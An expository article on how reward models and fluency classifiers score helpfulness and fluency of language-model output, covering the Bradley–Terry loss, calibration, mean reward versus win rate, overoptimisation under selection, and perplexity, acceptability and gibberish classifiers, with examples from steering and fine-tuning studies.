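# Scoring Helpfulness with Reward Models and Fluency with Classifiers: How the Scores Are Made, Where They Fail and How to Validate Them

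## What the two scores stand in for and when they are used

Researchers use trained models called reward models and fluency classifiers to grade machine-written text when they cannot ask people to do it. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that human raters would prefer. A fluency classifier takes a text and returns the probability that it is well formed. Researchers who alter a language model often report the reward as a measure of helpfulness and the probability as a measure of fluency, to show that the change has not spoiled the model's output.

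Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, faced a typical version of the problem. They pushed 14 language models towards or away from personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism by steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining by altering its internal activations as it generates text. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, describe a common way to do this. The researcher runs the model on many questions, pairing each with an answer that shows the behaviour and then with one that shows its opposite, and takes the difference between the two average activations as a vector v. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h at one layer for every new token: h ← h + αv. The multiplier α sets the strength. The text doesn't change if α is too small and is ruined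 if α is too large, so the researcher has to try many strengths and check the writing at each one. Blas and colleagues kept raising the strength until the text stopped being fluent, which they detected with a small classifier. They had no fixed end to their search, so paying a commercial model to grade the text could have cost any amount.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours with 1,000 prompts each, which makes 50,000 responses. A single rater spending one minute on each would need more than 830 hours, so human rating is impractical at this scale. The responses still need to be checked, because steering damages them. GPT-4.1 graded them on a scale of 0 to 100, and steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Two models that received the trait as a plain instruction in the prompt averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance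 and about 88 for coherence. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice, but a few bad settings are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Measuring only the intended trait would miss the damage that steering can do to the text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) includes a response from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a mid-sized Google model, steered so strongly that the text degenerated. The response scored 0 out of 2 for fluency but still scored +3 for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, on a scale from −5 to +5. Judged by the trait score alone, it would have counted as a success.

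### Helpfulness, fluency and the measures that replace them

Helpfulness is how well a response serves what the user asked for, as a human rater would judge it. Fluency is how well formed and natural a text reads, regardless of whether it is true or useful. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The response "Eggs have been part of the human diet for thousands of years, and cooks around the world prepare them in many ways" is fluent but unhelpful, because it doesn't answer the question. "For yolk firm you boiling egg ten minute, after put cold water for stop cook" is helpful despite its broken grammar, since it tells the user how long to boil the egg.

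Steering fairly easily produces failures of the first sort, where the text is fluent but doesn't do what was asked. Blas and colleagues print an essay on the film *Finding Nemo* that a Llama model wrote while they switched between several steering vectors. Under a vector for sadism, Nemo's devoted father becomes a manipulator who enjoys his son's suffering. They present the essay as evidence of flexible and fluent control, and it does support that claim. But the request was for a short essay about the film, and a fluency score can't detect that the essay is useless for that purpose.

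Careful rubrics therefore score the two qualities separately. The fluency instructions in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tell the grader to ignore factual content and relevance, and they give a middling 2 out of 4 to "The results was showing that experiment succeed good". *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores fluency from the response alone and uses a separate scale for whether the response addresses the instruction. Helpfulness scores are never completely separate from fluency. Most people would mark the egg instructions down a little for their grammar, and a reward model trained on their judgments will have learned some of that penalty.

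"Disfluency" here means malformed writing. In speech research, the word refers to hesitations, false starts, repeated syllables and fillers such as "um", which competent speakers produce all the time, so a classifier that detects fillers in transcripts is the wrong tool for checking whether a steered model still writes grammatical sentences.

A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure because it is easier to obtain than the one they care about. Reward is a proxy for helpfulness, and the output of a fluency classifier is a proxy for fluency. Both have alternatives. The older fluency score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it is low when the model gave high probability to each word that followed. Perplexity needs no labelled examples, which explains much of its popularity, but Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency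 Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that it is unreliable on its own, partly because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well.

The other alternative is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. A judge can grade helpfulness, fluency or anything else that can be described in a prompt, and most of the steering studies above use one. But Macocco and colleagues consider such ratings reliable only when they come from very large models, which are expensive to run. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, chose a reward model over a judge because of the judge's rate limits, its varying outputs from run to run and its dependence on a company's API. A researcher can download a reward model and a fluency classifier, run both on modest hardware and get the same scores each time.

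Helpfulness and fluency scores were meant to cover only part of what a reader might care about. Adarsh and colleagues compared steered and unsteered text on 15 features of discourse, including formality, use of evidence and depth of reasoning, across three models and 11 datasets. Of 495 statistical tests, 424 found a significant shift. Perplexity barely tracked these shifts. Its highest correlation with any of the features was 0.38, so a steered response can stay grammatical while losing much of its reasoning.

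### Where each score came from

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's preferences. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes a process in which a language model produces several responses to each prompt, a human annotator ranks them, and the rankings become training data for the reward model. Training adjusts the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one the annotator preferred, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The reward model's scores then guide further training of the language model, without an annotator.

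Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces human-feedback training from game playing and robotics in 2017 to text summarisation in 2020 and then to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, in 2022. Before that, researchers in translation and summarisation had used word-overlap metrics as rewards, counting how many words or phrases a text shared with a reference written by a person. Models learned to raise their scores by producing the right words in ungrammatical strings, and some researchers responded by adding further rewards by hand.

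A scorer built for training can also grade text that had no part in training. *RATE*, a paper on which attributes of a response raise its reward, says that reward models are widely used both to align language models and to evaluate them, and that they are black boxes in both roles. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), on making a model forget harmful or copyrighted material, is an early example of their use in evaluation. It used reward models to score answers to ordinary questions, aiming for scores close to the original model's, and measured fluency with perplexity. These checks were warranted because the models frequently produced a single character over and over after unlearning.

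Fluency classifiers come from a different field, style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning, such as turning casual sentences into formal ones. A system can achieve the target style but produce a malformed sentence, so researchers wanted an automatic check on form. One answer was to train a classifier on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of English sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. Blas and colleagues took their classifier from this work and counted a text as fluent when it scored at least 0.95 out of 1. This makes sense because steering also tries to change one property of a text and leave the rest alone, but a classifier that works on single rewritten sentences may not work on a five-paragraph answer.

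### One job in two literatures

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job. Both take generated text and return a goodness score, and both succeed to the extent that the score agrees with careful human raters. They differ in how the score is used, since a reward changes the model while a metric informs the people who build it. On this view, using a reward model to evaluate helpfulness is only a small change from its original use. Decades of experience with metrics also apply to reward models, but Gehrmann complains that the people who build reward models seldom consult it.

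Gehrmann supported this complaint by counting citations. The sample had up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, with roughly 10,000 citations per year for each field. Gehrmann assigned a cited paper to a field if its title or abstract contained a keyword, such as "metric" for evaluation or "reward" and "policy" for reward modelling. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers, and 15 to 20% of those in metric papers went to other metric papers. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10%. Many abstracts mention "metrics" without being about them, which would exaggerate the contact between the fields, and some work on evaluation never uses the word, which would hide it. The gap is wide enough that the overall pattern probably holds.

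Gehrmann ran two small experiments to test whether the two fields lose anything by working separately. One used a benchmark that tests whether reward models can identify which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. Its creators had concluded that the hard examples call for more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any existing translation metric. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, with the two best large models on that benchmark.

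| Accuracy on the hard examples (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The small metric wins clearly on translation into Chinese and comes within a point of the best result on translation into German. It does badly on translation into English, scoring 59% where guessing would give 50%. The table is better evidence for the modest claim that the benchmark's creators lacked a baseline they should have had than for the claim that metrics are generally superior.

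The other experiment had the opposite result. SEAHORSE is a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries, including whether each summary is attributable to its article, meaning that the article supports what the summary says. Gehrmann gave several large language models the same instructions as the human annotators and compared their answers with the human ones on 7,793 examples. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a correlation of 0.50, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o both reached 0.47. An older model trained on SEAHORSE's own data reached 0.59. That model had the advantage of learning from the same annotators whose answers it had to predict, and newer versions of the large models have since been released. The experiment also doesn't fit the thesis exactly, because the large models were LLM judges, not reward models that return a single learned number. Gehrmann concludes that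 it remains unclear whether judges have caught up with dedicated models on this task.

A metric usually measures one narrow quality under a fixed definition, while a reward model has to grade every sort of task. The preferences it is trained on may also reflect whether a response refused an improper request or avoided offensive language, according to the policy of the organisation that collected them. A change in average reward may therefore reflect a change in refusals as much as a change in usefulness. Reward-model benchmarks also mostly test whether the best of several responses gets the highest score, and seldom test whether the size of the score is meaningful. This is a problem for a paper whose main result is a difference between two average scores.

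Despite the similarities, Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge or one tool to replace the other, and cites Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### Whether the score helped to choose the outputs

Because of Goodhart's law, interpreting a score requires knowing whether the outputs were selected on it. Outputs are selected on a score if it affected which ones were produced or kept. This happens when a researcher trains against a reward model, filters training data with it, or uses best-of-n, which means drawing n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. A researcher who steers a model, collects whatever it writes and only then computes the scores has not selected on them. The same average reward is weaker evidence of quality after selection, because selection favours responses that the scorer overrates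 as well as good ones. With enough selection, the score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model write 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence, then picked one using a metric called COMET. The average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, a gain that would normally mean human readers saw a clear improvement. The score on a simpler metric, based on shared character sequences, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Character overlap is a crude measure, so this fall alone would prove little, but the researchers found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores. Using another metric for the final evaluation did not fully solve the problem, because metrics with similar training data tend to share errors.

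Fluency scores can become targets in the same way. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) uses a CoLA classifier as the reward that guides generation and also reports CoLA classification accuracy as the result. This accuracy is a fair test of whether the guidance works, but not independent evidence that the sentences read well.

Many steering studies fall between the extremes. Blas and colleagues end their search when the classifier rejects the text, so the search itself partly ensures a high score from that classifier at the chosen strength. Yang and colleagues choose one strength per method using a combined score that includes fluency. They make this choice on the same prompts they use for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may make the chosen setting look somewhat too good. Picking one strength out of a handful is still selection,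 though it puts far less pressure on a score than picking one response out of 20 for every prompt.

Selection can also enter through shared data, which is easy to overlook. Pant fine-tuned a small model on a public set of human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic, and the share of responses to 50 test prompts that a reward model counted as helpful rose from 22% to 66%. The reward model was not used in the fine-tuning, but it had been trained on the same preference set. Some of the 44-point gain may be real helpfulness and some may come from a style that both models learned from that set, and the reward scores alone cannot separate the two.

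## Computing a helpfulness score with a reward model

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The model is usually a language model whose final layer has been changed to output one number instead of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) uses the common design, in which a linear layer converts the network's internal representation of the token that ends the response into a reward r(x, y) for prompt x and response y.

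Annotators never supply that number. They only choose between two responses, so training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, gives each response a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as p = e^r lets the score r take any value, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

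P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, over all the pairs, the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the model already scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. If the model scores the chosen response 3 points below the rejected one, the loss is 3.05 and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

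Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to rate the strength of each preference, m, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and tried two ways of adding m to the loss. The first subtracts m from the score gap inside σ, so a strongly preferred response needs a wider gap before the loss becomes small. The second multiplies the whole loss by m, much like showing the model a strong preference several times. Both change the size of the gaps between scores, which matters when a researcher wants to interpret those gaps as probabilities.

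### What the loss leaves undetermined

The two scores in the loss always belong to the same prompt. Take any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt and add it to every score: r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The gap is the same, so the probability and the loss are also unchanged. A reward model could add 10 points to every response about cooking and subtract 10 from every response about tax law, and still fit the annotators' choices exactly as well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method (DPO) for training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves the same result for rankings of any number of responses.

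The scores therefore have no meaningful zero, and you can't tell from a score's sign whether a response is good or bad. On the responses in a standard benchmark, the best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in its pair.

The scores also have no fixed unit, but for a different reason. Doubling every score changes the loss, so training with the plain formula settles on some scale. That scale depends on how consistent the annotators were, how long the training ran and which variant of the loss the developers chose. A one-point gain on one reward model therefore can't be compared with a one-point gain on another.

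*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the prompt-specific part of the score varies in six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two collections of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. On HelpSteer2, between 34% and 64% of the variation in each model's scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. The paper also set a cut-off score for each model that let through 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-off let through 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six models. The two collections differ in their responses and raters, so part of that increase may reflect a real difference in helpfulness, but a researcher who applied the HelpSteer cut-off to HelpSteer2 would have no way of telling.

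The prompt-specific part of the raw scores carried some information about which prompts had received good answers in an experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. When they kept the top-scoring 30% of all HelpSteer responses, the kept set had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, which removes the prompt-specific part but preserves every within-prompt ranking. The average rating of the kept set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee that raw scores carry this information, and three of the six models were trained on direct ratings instead of pairs.

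Two systems being compared must answer the same prompts, so that the constant c(x) cancels in every comparison. If they answer different prompts, the difference between their average scores reflects both the difference in quality and the difference in constants. Discarding one system's empty or broken outputs before averaging causes the same problem, because the averages then cover different prompts. It also hides failures that the evaluation was supposed to catch.

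### Choosing the reward model

A reward model reproduces its annotators' idea of a good response, so their instructions are the first thing to read. Many preference datasets contain little information about what annotators were asked to value, because they record only which response won. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argued in *HelpSteer* that a model trained on such data can learn to favor incidental features such as length. They had a contractor's raters score each response separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

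*HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes the successor, which covers 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three raters scored every response. A 4 for helpfulness meant that the response was completely aligned with the spirit of the request, a 2 that it missed the overall goal in some way, and a 0 that it missed the essence of what the user wanted. Raters were to take the request quite literally. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The response "No" earns a 4, while a full sentence saying that there are none earns a 3. Under the guidelines, raters were also to prefer a response that declines for lack of internet access to one that makes up facts.

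A model trained on these ratings has five outputs in its final layer, one per attribute, and training minimises the squared difference between each output and the human rating. Unlike in a Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to every score for a prompt would raise the loss, so the scores stay roughly on the 0-to-4 scale and a 3 has a stated meaning. The developers then combined the five outputs into one score using a set of weights.

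| Attribute | Agreement between raters | Correlation with rated helpfulness | Weight in the combined score (340B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 | −0.33 |

Agreement here is a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The values are high partly because the team and its contractor excluded about half of all the annotations. The weights in the last column deserve more caution, because complex language has a larger weight than helpfulness, although the raters' helpfulness scores hardly tracked it. The developers had searched for the weights that gave the highest accuracy on a reward-model benchmark, so the combined score is tuned to that benchmark.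 Someone who wants a helpfulness score should use the helpfulness output alone, which lowered the 340-billion-parameter model's benchmark accuracy by only about one point. They should also check which output that is, because these models have nine outputs for compatibility with older code, and the first four received no training. A script that takes the first number will therefore return a meaningless value.

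HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct comparisons of the same pairs of responses. Annotators chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie, or marked that neither response was valid. They were told to prioritize following the prompt, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. Because formatting ranked above clarity, a steering method that made a model stop using headings and lists could lower its score from a reward model trained on these preferences, even if the content stayed the same.

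Comparisons capture differences that ratings miss. In nearly half of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on matched data, the best of each performed almost equally well, with benchmark accuracy of 93.0% for the ratings model and 92.7% for the Bradley–Terry model. Either kind is suitable for comparing two systems that answer the same prompts.

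Ratings have an advantage when scores must be compared across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small ratings models and Bradley–Terry models on HelpSteer2 pairs and used each to select the best 30% of a mixed pool. The set selected with the 1.7-billion-parameter ratings model had an average human rating 0.18 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model's set.

The training data also limits where a score applies. HelpSteer2 contains only English prompts, leaves out coding tasks because the raters lacked the expertise, and relies on raters in the United States. Other reward models have different gaps, which aren't always documented. Of the six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied most closely, three came with no statement on whether their training data included HelpSteer2. A researcher using one of those three can't rule out the kind of overlap that made Pant's result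 hard to interpret, where the reward model and the fine-tuned model had learned from the same preferences.

### Formatting and truncation

Chat models and most reward models take conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski formatted every conversation with the template for the reward model they were using and made the response to be scored the final assistant turn. A reward model still returns a score when the markers are missing, so nothing alerts the researcher to the mistake.

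The wording around the response also affects the score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on ethics and stereotype datasets that weren't written as conversations. Its first layout presented some items as answers to the same yes/no question and others with no instruction, and five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59. With an instruction that matched the task, the same five scored between 0.69 and 0.79. A poor result on such datasets may therefore be due more to the layout than to the reward model.

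In a steering experiment, one system may receive the instruction "be agreeable" in its prompt while another has agreeableness added through its activations. The reward model should score both responses against the user's original request. Otherwise, it scores them on different tasks.

Long responses cause a further problem because every reward model limits the length of its input. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut inputs at 4,096 tokens, which removes the end of a long response. The score depends on the representation of the last token, so a truncated response is scored as though the writer had broken off mid-sentence. If one system writes longer answers than the other, more of its responses will be truncated, so a paper should report the share of truncated responses for each system.

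A reward can also change when only the layout of a response changes. *reWordBench* (2025) found large changes in reward after swapping the answer formats of two responses to a maths question. Any clean-up of the text, such as stripping markup, should therefore apply to both systems. Small numerical differences matter much less. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on another type of graphics card at higher precision, the correlations with the original scores were at least 0.9996. They also checked their set-up by reproducing published benchmark results, and in 12 comparisons they came within one percentage point. A wrong template would probably have caused a much larger discrepancy.

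### Mean score and win rate

Researchers usually summarise the per-response scores as a mean reward or a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a system scores higher than a baseline, often the unmodified model. The two measures can rank the system and the baseline differently, even on only three prompts.

| Prompt | System A | System B | Gap (A − B) | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
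| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.33 | +0.67 | 0.57 |

System A has a higher mean than System B, 2.0 to 1.33, entirely because of the first prompt, and System B wins the other two. Adding 10 to both scores on the first prompt would raise the means to 5.33 and 4.67 but leave the gap and the win rate unchanged. This is another reason to report differences from a baseline and not the means alone.

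The mean gap depends on the size of each difference, so a few prompts with extreme differences can determine it. Averaging the gaps also treats a point as equivalent on every prompt, which is doubtful. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, then compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. The relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt, so a gap of 3 points might separate the best answers from the worst on one prompt but two middling answers on another.

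The win rate avoids this problem because it uses only the order within each prompt. But it counts a lead of 0.01 as a full win, and it treats a slight loss the same as a disastrous one. This is a serious weakness for evaluating a steered model. If steering breaks the model completely on 5% of prompts and improves it very slightly on the rest, the win rate will be 95%.

Reporting both summaries takes little effort, and if they conflict, that is a reason to read the responses with the largest gaps. Neither summary corrects the reward model's errors. *CHARM* (2025) found that a reward model could systematically overvalue particular language models. It compared win rates derived from reward scores with those implied by people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

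### Turning score gaps into probabilities

The last column of the table converts each gap into a probability using the Bradley–Terry formula. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response, a gap of 1 to 73% and a gap of 2 to 88%. Averaging these probabilities over the prompts gives a third summary, which reflects the size of each gap without letting one prompt dominate. Here the average is 57% in favor of A.

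Each gap has to be converted to a probability before averaging. Applying the formula to the mean gap of 0.67 would give 66%, because the huge gap on the first prompt would count in full. As a probability, it can't count for more than 1.

The conversion is only as accurate as the reward model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested this by grouping pairs of responses by score gap and checking how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula very closely. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, so people agreed with it a little more often than its score gaps implied. According to the paper, the probabilities can be trusted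 only for responses that resemble the training data. Heavily steered text may not resemble that data.

The formula also depends on the loss used in training. If the developers subtracted a margin or gave strong preferences extra weight, a score gap of 1 no longer means a 73% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred, even on text similar to the training data. Filtering the labels has a similar effect. HelpSteer2-Preference leaves out pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or whose average preference rounded to zero, so a model trained on it predicts the preferences of raters who broadly agreed. An individual user's choice would be harder to predict, and the formula would probably overstate how often that user prefers the higher-scored response.

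These faults can be corrected with some human comparisons. *WildReward* (2026) fitted two extra parameters, a slope and an offset, that adjust the model's output before σ converts it to a probability. It used half of a labelled benchmark for the fit and the other half to measure the remaining error. A researcher could do the same with a few hundred labelled pairs from the systems being compared. If that isn't feasible, it is safer to report the score gaps without converting them to probabilities.

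High benchmark accuracy suggests that a reward model is well calibrated but doesn't guarantee it. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) had reward models score four candidate responses to each prompt, then used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into probabilities that each response was the best. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. They suggest that a small slip in the latter tasks makes a response wrong, so a graded score is a poor guide to correctness.

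### A study that ranked four models by reward

Pant's study of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, illustrates most of these choices. It compared the base model with three further-trained versions: one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses; one with DPO, which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones; and one with SFT followed by DPO. All four models answered the same 100 prompts, of which 50 were ordinary and 50 contained the words "kill", "murder" or "rape". A reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa, then scored every response.

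Pant chose this reward model partly because LLM judges had practical drawbacks, and partly because toxicity classifiers and keyword filters seemed too brittle to recognise subtle harm or usefulness. Another reason was that the model had learned from human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Scores typically ran from −10 to +3. After looking through a range of responses, Pant counted a response to an ordinary prompt as helpful if it scored above −2, and a response to a violent prompt as harmless if it scored −3 or more.

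| Version | Helpful (%) | Mean reward, ordinary prompts | Harmless (%) | Mean reward, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22 | −2.89 | 42 | −3.60 |
| SFT | 56 | −1.32 | 48 | −3.52 |
| DPO | 46 | −2.35 | 36 | −3.58 |
| SFT + DPO | 66 | −1.15 | 44 | −3.68 |

On the ordinary prompts, the rate and the mean rank the four versions in the same order. Every altered version leads the base model by a wide margin, but SFT + DPO leads SFT by only five prompts out of 50. On the violent prompts, the two rankings differ. SFT + DPO is second by rate and last by mean, and DPO is the reverse. The means span only 0.16 points, so the ranking by rate depends largely on where the cut-off falls. The abstract states that SFT + DPO beat the others on all metrics, but SFT alone had a higher harmlessness rate (48% against 44%).

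Using the same prompts for all four versions was sound, and so was switching off random sampling, which makes the responses repeatable. The cut-offs are harder to defend, because nothing in the reward model's training makes −2 the boundary between helpful and unhelpful responses. Responses were also limited to 50 tokens, so the reward model often scored only the opening of an answer. Pant reports that the base model sometimes returned empty or irrelevant text, which received very low scores and pulled its averages down. Counting how often each altered version outscored the base model on the same prompt would have limited the influence of those failures and needed no cut-off.

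## Computing a fluency score with a classifier

A fluency score depends only on the text, so it needs neither a prompt nor a second response for comparison. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, define perplexity, the older fluency score, for a text x of T tokens and a language model M as

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p_M(x_t | x_<t) ),

where the sum runs over all T tokens and p_M(x_t | x_<t) is the probability that M gave to token t after seeing the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a blind guess among four equally likely tokens.

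### Why researchers moved away from perplexity

Perplexity has a minimum of 1 and no upper limit. A ten-token sentence in which every token has a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If a rare surname with a probability of one in a million replaces one of those tokens, the perplexity rises to 7.4, although the sentence is just as well formed. A few unusual texts can therefore dominate an average.

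Bad text can also get a good score without being repetitive. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, point out that unnatural sentences tend to have low perplexity if they consist of common words. They surveyed 23 papers on style transfer and found that only ten measured fluency, nine of them with perplexity.

A text's perplexity can vary greatly depending on what comes before it. Ardoin and colleagues compared news summaries by four language models with summaries by journalists. When they included the news article in the model's input, a model's own summary had lower perplexity than a journalist's in at least 97% of random pairings. Without the article, the figure fell to 32% to 52%.

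Steering is meant to make a model write things it would otherwise rarely write, so successfully steered text will have a high perplexity under the original model even if the prose is perfect. For this reason, Ardoin and colleagues treat perplexity mainly as a measure of how far the steered text has moved from the original model's usual output.

A classifier's score is always between 0 and 1. A well-formed sentence can score close to 1 even if it contains a rare name. The meaning of a low score depends on the bad examples used in training. Researchers have used four main kinds of training data.

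### Acceptability classifiers

Krishna and colleagues replaced perplexity with a classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it, on the CoLA corpus of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The sentences are mostly short examples from linguistics books and articles, and the labels come from the linguists who wrote them.

A classifier trained this way can detect faults inside a sentence, such as a missing word, a verb that doesn't agree with its subject or an impossible word order. Because its training data contained no paragraphs, it hasn't learned to lower the score of a sentence that contradicts or repeats the one before.

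Krishna and colleagues used a classifier that passed or failed each sentence, and reported the share that passed. When sentences were rewritten to be more formal or informal, 52.5% and 53.7% of the output from two earlier systems passed, compared with 90.4% for their own. Copying the input unchanged scored 88.4%, because the input was already fluent.

### Classifiers that separate human from machine text

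In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) measured naturalness, meaning how much a text looks like something a person could have written, because people often write ungrammatically and a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. They studied three systems that turned negative Yelp reviews into positive ones and vice versa. For each system, they trained a classifier to distinguish the original human reviews from the system's rewrites. A system's naturalness score was the share of its rewrites that the classifier rated as more natural than the originals.

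This approach can detect faults that nobody thought to label, since the classifier can use any regular difference between the two sets of texts. But Mir and colleagues had to train a new classifier for each system, and scores from different classifiers aren't directly comparable.

Scoring fluency by how easily a text can be told apart from human writing also works less well now, because a text can be recognisably machine-written without being badly written, and good machine prose would be marked down. Ardoin and colleagues fed short news summaries back into the models that had written some of them, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations. Even without the original article, it separated a model's summaries from human ones with a score above 98%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing capitals and punctuation and matching the lengths changed its accuracy by less than half a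 percentage point.

### Gibberish detectors

Unlearning can cause far worse problems in a model's text than grammatical errors. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) introduces a common benchmark for unlearning methods that includes a measure called forget fluency, which applies a gibberish detector to the model's answers about the material it should have forgotten. Unlearned models are especially likely to produce random or nonsensical text in these answers, so a fluency check on unrelated questions could miss the damage.

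Jindal (2021), in *Gibberish Detector*, describes the classifier that Dorna and colleagues used. It sorts English text into four classes.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Strings that aren't words | dfdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd |
| Word salad | Real words that make no sense together | 22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai |
| Mild gibberish | Errors of grammar or word sense that obscure the meaning | Madhur study in a teacher |
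| Clean | A complete, meaningful sentence | I love this website |

Jindal suggests merging classes to make the test stricter or looser. Suppose a response gets probabilities of 0.02 for noise, 0.08 for word salad, 0.35 for mild gibberish and 0.55 for clean. Its fluency score is 0.55 if only clean text counts as fluent and 0.90 if mild gibberish counts too, so a paper should state which classes it merged. The standard interface returns the most likely class and its probability. If a script averages these probabilities and ignores the classes, a response classified as noise with a probability of 0.99 will raise the average fluency score.

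The detector reached 97.4% accuracy on its validation data, but the examples above are all single phrases or short sentences, and long answers from a chat model may be harder to classify.

A text can also be free of gibberish and still be bad. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steered two Llama models towards 31 values, such as justice and tradition, and reported response length and a repetition rate alongside the gibberish rate. It compared probe-calibrated steering, which adjusts the strength to each input, with two methods that use strengths fixed in advance.

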